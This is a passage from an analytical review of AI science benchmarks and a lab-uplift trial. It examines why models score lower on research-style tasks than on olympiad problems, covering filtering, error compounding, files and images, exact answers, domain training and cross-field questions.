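The trial had too few successes, nine in total, to detect a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI help raised the success rate from about 7% to more than 20%. The result is good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

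Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completed a late step must also have completed the earlier ones. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

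The trial measured both what the models knew and how well people could use them. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that had a researcher on the trial, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models find problems. A more experienced user might have got better advice from the same model.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, according to METR. That isn't unusual, since LAB-Bench, which needs no physical work, cost $2.9 million, also according to METR. The trial's slowness is a bigger problem, because AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Testers can rerun a written benchmark on each new model within days.

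### Moving the point of failure

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined one of the five tasks, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the work by hand. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and 12 succeeded. That gives a success rate of 21% for the manual step, which suggests that lack of practical skill was the main obstacle.

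But many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used, and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had used the right combination but the wrong method. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so the 12 successes imply a success rate of up to 41% for the manual step.

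| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate of the manual step | 21% | up to 41% |
| Failures due to the choice | 4 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

The number of successes is the same in the recount, so the trial's main result is too, but the explanation for the failures changes. Wrong choices account for 65% of the failures in the recount, compared with 8% in the original count. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12.

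The 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the people who chose wrongly would have managed the manual work. They may have been less capable in general, in which case correct choices would have helped them less. The recount also uses only each person's last attempt, although participants could try as often as they liked. Someone who first chose correctly, failed at the manual work and then switched to a wrong choice would be counted as having chosen wrongly. If five of the 31 had done that, the manual success rate would be 12 out of 34, or 35%. The estimate is also uncertain in both directions, because with only 29 people, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 24% to 61%.

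The recount also limits what we can conclude from the trial about newer systems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. Better advice can reduce wrong choices without improving anyone's manual skills.

A study of an ordinary laboratory procedure could measure failures of planning and failures of manual work separately. Novices would be randomly assigned either to follow a plan that experts had already shown to work or to write their own with a model's help. Experienced technicians would then carry out the plans the novices wrote. If the technicians also failed, the plans would be the likely cause. If novices failed even with the proven plan, the difficulty would lie in the manual work.

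## Why do the scores fall?

GPT-5.2 scores 52 points lower on FrontierScience's Research tasks than on its Olympiad problems. The two sets differ in several ways, so the fall has more than one possible cause. Most comparisons between general and specialised tests have this problem. But the competing explanations lead to different predictions, and some of the evidence fits one better than another.

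| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Test makers removed the tasks that models could do | The models used for the filtering lose the most |
| The model has to find its own evidence | The same question gets harder when nobody supplies the source |
| The reasoning is longer | Scores fall as steps are added, even when each step is easy |
| Tasks involve files or exact outputs | Scores hardly fall on text-only tasks with flexible answers |
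| Models lack specialised knowledge | Training in the field, or looking facts up, closes most of the gap |
| Tasks combine several fields | Scores hardly fall on tasks within one field |

### Filtering

Adversarial filtering lowers scores by design. But OpenAI filtered both FrontierScience sets, so filtering can explain the gap between their scores only if it was stricter on the Research tasks. The published rules suggest it was stricter on the Olympiad tasks. Wang and colleagues sent back any Olympiad draft that a model solved, but they could presumably keep a Research draft on which a model scored five points out of ten.

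The filter would also have had to be extremely lopsided to produce the whole gap. Suppose GPT-5.2 could have passed 77% of the Research drafts, the same as its Olympiad score. To lower that to 25%, the filter would have had to remove nine out of ten of the drafts the model could pass, but none of the Olympiad problems it could solve. A milder imbalance could still explain part of the gap. If the filter removed half of the Research drafts that GPT-5.2 could pass and left the Olympiad set alone, the unfiltered Research pass rate would have been 40%, and the gap 37 points.

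Claude Opus 4.5's and Grok 4's scores fell about as much as GPT-5.2's, which also counts against this explanation. OpenAI filtered tasks with its own models, so if the filter had selected Research tasks that are especially hard for those models, other companies' models should have lost less. The filter may still have selected for weaknesses that all these models share.

### Similar skills in a more realistic format

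LAB-Bench tested practical biology skills, such as reading a figure or finding the mistake in a protocol, through multiple-choice questions that often supplied the evidence. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote a successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks on similar skills. The model now has to write its own answer and often find the evidence too. The models they tested included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

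In the April 2026 results, scores were lower in every task family that the two benchmarks share, with drops of 26 to 46 percentage points for different models. The changes in format varied by family:

| Task family | What changed in LABBench2 | What the results showed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from papers | Open answers replaced options | Web search helped substantially |
| Figures and tables | The model may get the image, the whole paper or neither | Scores fell at each stage |
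| Supplementary files | Open answers replaced options | Scores stayed well below those for papers' main text |
| Databases | Questions covered more sources and more obscure records | Among the hardest tasks, even with tools |
| DNA and protein sequences | The sequence may be in the prompt, in a file or left for the model to find | Prompt and file gave similar scores, but finding the sequence went very badly |
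| Faulty protocols | Protocols became longer and more complex | Scores fell, as in the other families |
| Planning DNA cloning | A complete design replaced a question about one detail | Tools helped substantially, but there are only 14 tasks |

Losing the answer options explains some of the drop, though probably not most of it. Blind guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, which is less than even the smallest drop. (Options can help in other ways, for example by letting a model rule out wrong answers.)

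The new questions may also be harder than the old ones. The figure and table tasks avoid this problem by presenting each figure or table in three versions. The model receives the image in one, the whole paper in another, and neither in the third, where it has to find the paper first. The evidence it needs is the same in all three, so filtering and missing biological knowledge are poor explanations for the falling scores. Models seem to have trouble finding the right paper, and then the right place in it.

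On the sequence tasks, models did nearly as well with a sequence in a file as with one in the prompt, so opening a file wasn't the main difficulty. Some of the low file scores occurred because GPT-5.2 Pro's interface didn't accept the necessary file types.

Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone won't be enough, because models also need to get better at finding and navigating sources. That seems right for LABBench2, but trouble with sources can't explain the fall on FrontierScience. Both of its sets are text-only, and the models answered without web access, yet GPT-5.2's score fell further there than any model's did on LABBench2.

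### Do small errors add up?

LifeSciBench tasks average four steps, and small error rates can compound across them, as in GeneBench-Pro's chains of decisions. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets all four right only 66% of the time if its mistakes are independent (0.9⁴). A model could therefore do badly on these tasks even if no single step is very hard for it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when they have to be right every time. Its 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants, are easy for people. In one, models must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them.

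In November 2026, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often each model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four variants in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

That loss is much smaller than it would be if mistakes were independent. With an average accuracy of about 97%, the models would then have got all 16 answers right only 60% of the time. They did better because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every recorded attempt.

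Mistakes on different variants were almost independent, however. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a given variant correctly on all four attempts 93.8% of the time. If the variants were fully independent, it would do this for all four variants 77.4% of the time, close to the actual 80.5%. The steps of a research task are more like different questions than repeated attempts at one question, so multiplying success rates may be a reasonable guide to how errors accumulate across them.

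The loss was much larger for weaker models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite falling from 69% to 19%. If errors add up in the same way on research tasks, a modest improvement in each step could raise the overall score a lot. People weren't perfectly consistent either. Four people tried one question from each group, and all four got it right in only 86 of the 136 groups, even though the team had dropped questions that fewer than three people solved.

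(The exam also suggests that filtering can lose its effect quickly. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model from an earlier set had failed at least once, and within months the best new models were answering nearly all of them.)

### When one mistake leads to another

In a real project, one mistake can spoil the steps that follow, which can't happen in Humanity's First Exam because its questions are separate. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and bioinformatics. Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and in 38.5% of those runs they never noticed the mistake.

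A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. The annotators marked only the first mistake in each of the 102 bioinformatics runs, so this figure comes only from the programming and computer-use runs and may not hold for scientific work.

Both findings suggest that multiplying the steps' success rates overstates the fall in scores. In the four-step example, an agent that recovered from 30.5% of its failed runs would succeed 76% of the time, instead of the 66% that multiplication gives. Success is also more likely when mistakes cluster in the same runs. If each step is right 90% of the time on average, the chance of getting all four right can range from 60%, if no run contains two mistakes, to 90%, if the mistakes always occur in the same runs. The chance moves towards 90% when one mistake tends to cause another.

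*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats multiplying the success rates of individual steps as a baseline, because recovery from errors and dependence between steps can make the overall rate higher or lower. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this calculation "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

The clearest evidence that length lowers scores comes from tasks that researchers can lengthen without making each step harder. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models' accuracy drops rapidly on long puzzles even when each step is simple. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) introduces a benchmark that systematically adds steps to agents' tasks, and notes that the point at which agents start to fail differs between fields.

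The evidence from science is less direct. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) sorted astronomy olympiad problems into short, medium and long. Every model they compared scored lower on the medium problems than on the short ones, and lower still on the long ones. But they sorted the problems partly by how much reasoning each seemed to need, so the long ones may have been harder in other ways too.

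### Can length explain the FrontierScience gap?

If a Research task were a chain of steps, each as hard as an Olympiad problem, GPT-5.2's scores of 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research would imply about 5.3 steps per task, since 0.77 to the power of 5.3 is about 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5's scores would imply 5.0 steps and Grok 4's would imply 4.4, which is fairly close agreement for such a crude model.

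The agreement does not hold for later systems. Agents-A1's scores imply 3.9 steps per task, while those of the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B imply 8.8. The same tasks can't be more than twice as long for one system as for another, so something else must explain the difference. Test conditions may explain part of it, but if each task took five steps, Qwen should have solved about nine of the 60 tasks, and it solved two.

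Accumulated mistakes don't seem to be the main reason scores fall. On CritPt, GPT-5 did only slightly better when it was given the correct answers to earlier steps.

More reasoning effort should help with slips because it gives a model a chance to check its work. On Humanity's First Exam, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55% to 98%. But extra reasoning removed only 9% of GPT-5.2's failures on FrontierScience's Research tasks, so most of those failures don't look like slips the model could have caught by checking.

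Wang and colleagues read the models' answers and found logical errors, trouble with niche concepts, wrong calculations and factual mistakes. They don't say how common each was, which would have helped separate these explanations.

### Files and images

On LifeSciBench in June 2026, GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. The totals imply roughly 350 text-only tasks and 400 with files or links, so the 17-point difference is nearly five times its standard error. GPT-5.5's pass rate fell less, from 29.9% to 21.9%.

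The two groups contain different tasks, so the ones with files may simply be harder. Analysing a large dataset would probably be difficult however the model received the data. Liu and colleagues observed the problem most often when a model had to extract information from a large file or complex figure and then use it in a decision. Models could be struggling with the files themselves, or these tasks could be harder for other reasons.

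GPT-Rosalind led GPT-5.5 by 15 points on text-only tasks and by six points on the others. Its relative advantage also shrank, from about 50% to about 30%, which suggests that the lead didn't narrow only because the other tasks were harder and both models scored lower. Whatever makes GPT-Rosalind better at life science seems to help less when the evidence is in a file.

Models struggle with images even when no science is involved. About 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on visual ones. People found the visual questions the easiest of all, so a task that is hard for a model isn't necessarily hard for a scientist.

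*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interpret laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The benchmark first appeared in August 2026 and has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. In an updated comparison of 28 models, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%.

Han and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. The most common cause was imprecise reading of images, which accounted for about a third of a typical model's errors. The next, at about a fifth, was relying on prior knowledge when the image showed something else. For example, a model might name a familiar mechanism instead of the one in the data. More knowledge wouldn't fix that kind of error and could make it worse.

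The team also removed the images and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average, from about 35.5% to 21%. The team had tried to exclude questions answerable from the text alone, but the models still got about a fifth right without the images, so a correct answer on this benchmark doesn't always come from reading the image. The models pointed out that something was missing and declined to answer in only 9.2% of responses. This isn't clear evidence of overconfidence, because the instructions asked for an answer.

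Lama and colleagues found a similar difference in astronomy. GPT-5.5 earned 71% of the available credit on text-only problems and 59% on problems with images. As with LifeSciBench, the two groups contain different problems.

### Exact answers

GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of LifeSciBench tasks overall, according to OpenAI. It passed only 14.8% of those that required a number, 24.0% of those that required a biological sequence or chemical structure, and 27.3% of those that required a designed DNA construct.

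OpenAI acknowledges that stricter grading may explain some of this. An explanation can be slightly wrong and still earn most of its points, but a small calculation error can take an answer below the pass mark. Near misses are common on Humanity's First Exam, where 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined were off by one or had a single wrong element.

But requiring an exact answer can't be a serious obstacle in itself. Nearly all of FrontierScience's Olympiad problems require one, and models score far higher on them than on the open-ended Research tasks. The numerical tasks in LifeSciBench must be hard for some other reason as well. Perhaps the number usually has to come from an attached dataset, in which case the low scores on tasks with files and on tasks with numerical answers would partly come from the same tasks. Liu and colleagues don't say how much the two groups overlap.

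Models sometimes fail to produce exact outputs for mechanical reasons. Copying a sequence of 3,000 letters without an error is a poor test of biological understanding, and people use software for it. When Laurent and colleagues gave models tools, probably including code to handle the sequences, scores on these tasks rose substantially and the differences between models shrank. Without such tools, a model can look worse at biology than it is.

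### Is specialised knowledge missing?

Science-trained models scored lower than general-purpose models on Science Edge Evaluation, which is some evidence against the explanation that models fail because they don't know enough science. Four science-trained models averaged 25.0%, while 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. The best science-trained model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, reached 29.0%.

That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of science training itself. All four science-trained models belong to the Intern series, while the general-purpose group includes the newest and most expensive models from several companies. Han and colleagues warn that the groups also differ in size, training and settings. A fairer test would compare a science-trained model with the general-purpose model it came from.

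The astronomy study by Lama and colleagues gets closer to this. In September 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 70.8% on 204 text-only problems, more than twice the 33.3% of AstroSage 70B, the best astronomy-trained model. But the researchers also compared each astronomy model with a general one of about the same size:

| Astronomy-trained model | General-purpose model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B, 33.3% | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 26.0% | +7.4 |
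| AstroSage 8B, 10.0% | Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7% | +8.3 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B, 8.3% | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 12.0% | −3.7 |

Training on astronomy may have helped AstroSage 70B, though with 204 problems a seven-point difference could be due to chance. Whether it helped AstroSage 8B depends on which model it is compared with. AstroSage 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B, but that model appears to be a version that was not trained to follow instructions, which would hurt its score on almost any exam. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has that training, scored two points higher than AstroSage 8B.

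GPT-5.5 scored 37.5 points higher than AstroSage 70B, a gap about five times the apparent benefit of astronomy training. So on these problems, a more capable general model did much better than an older model with extra training. However, the problems are olympiad questions, which need less specialised knowledge than research does. They were also publicly available, so the larger models may have seen some of them in training.

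GPT-Rosalind's ten-point lead over GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench suggests that specialisation helps, but Liu and colleagues don't say how the two models are related, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from life-science training. *FrontierMat* provides clearer evidence, because its gain of nearly 19 points came from giving a single model extra training in materials science.

GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms, 7.9 points higher on designing experiments and 7.8 points higher on criticising or validating work. On criteria that required the model to construct something, such as a sequence, the difference was only 0.1 points. Its advantage was therefore not mainly in answers that require specialised formats. Its training may have taught it facts and also given it practice at making the judgements that experts reward.

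Giving models web search tests more directly whether they lack facts. Han and colleagues let 11 models search the web while answering the researchers' questions, and ten could also run code. Every model improved, but Gemini 4 Argon, which could search but not run code, rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, at nine points.

The team traced about 340 corrected answers, or about 3% of the 11 models' 12,276 answers, to facts that the models had looked up. Using tools also turned 250 correct answers into wrong ones, often because the model incorrectly combined what it found with the original evidence. Missing facts that a search can supply therefore explain only a small part of the failures on this benchmark.

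This doesn't rule out missing knowledge of other kinds. Much of what a laboratory scientist knows isn't written down, and a model may not recognise when it needs to look something up. The LabBench hint test also suggests that a model can have the knowledge it needs without applying it. Training in a field might also improve how a model applies its knowledge, so it is hard to tell from a better score whether the model has learned new facts or become better at using old ones.

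### Combining fields

A model might know two fields well and still struggle with a problem that needs both. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XDomainBench*, built 8,598 sessions of linked questions covering 20 fields, each drawing on one to four of them. A session counts as a success if the model gets a large enough share of its questions right. In the results from May 2026, six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged these success rates on questions with definite answers:

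| Fields in the session | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One | 38.7% |
| Two | 28.1% |
| Three | 26.7% |
| Four | 27.1% |

Nearly all of the fall in the session results comes with the second field, so they don't show the accelerating collapse that Gong and colleagues describe. A stricter measure of individual answers does fall slightly faster at the end, from 28.8% with one field to 25.8%, 22.5% and 18.2% as more are added.

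Scores were already lower on the first question of a mixed session, before any earlier answer could have misled the model. This is evidence that scores fall in mixed sessions for some reason other than accumulated errors. That reason may not be the combination of fields itself, because a question about two fields may just be harder.

The benchmark's ranking is also odd. On single-field sessions, the open model Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 42.5% for GPT-5.2. Gong and colleagues credit its design, which divides work among specialised parts of the network. They may be right, but a 47-point lead for the smaller model makes the scoring look suspicious. The main measures compare an answer's wording with a reference, so answers in a particular style may score higher. When a judge model assessed meaning instead, scores were higher but declined similarly as the number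 of fields grew.

Science Edge Evaluation gives a similar result with newer models and questions written by experts. The 28 models averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that crossed disciplines. They averaged about 39% on questions labelled with either one or two subfields, 33% on those with three, and 31% on those with four. The average was highest, at 42.1%, on questions with five labels, but there were only nine of these, too few to mean much.

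Models therefore seem to score roughly 7 to 11 points lower on these two benchmarks when tasks cross fields. This isn't a general rule, since GPT-Rosalind did unusually well on LifeSciBench's laboratory-to-patient tasks. Combining fields probably doesn't explain the FrontierScience gap either. Its Research tasks come from their writers' own specialities, so most of them probably require deep knowledge of one narrow area rather than several.
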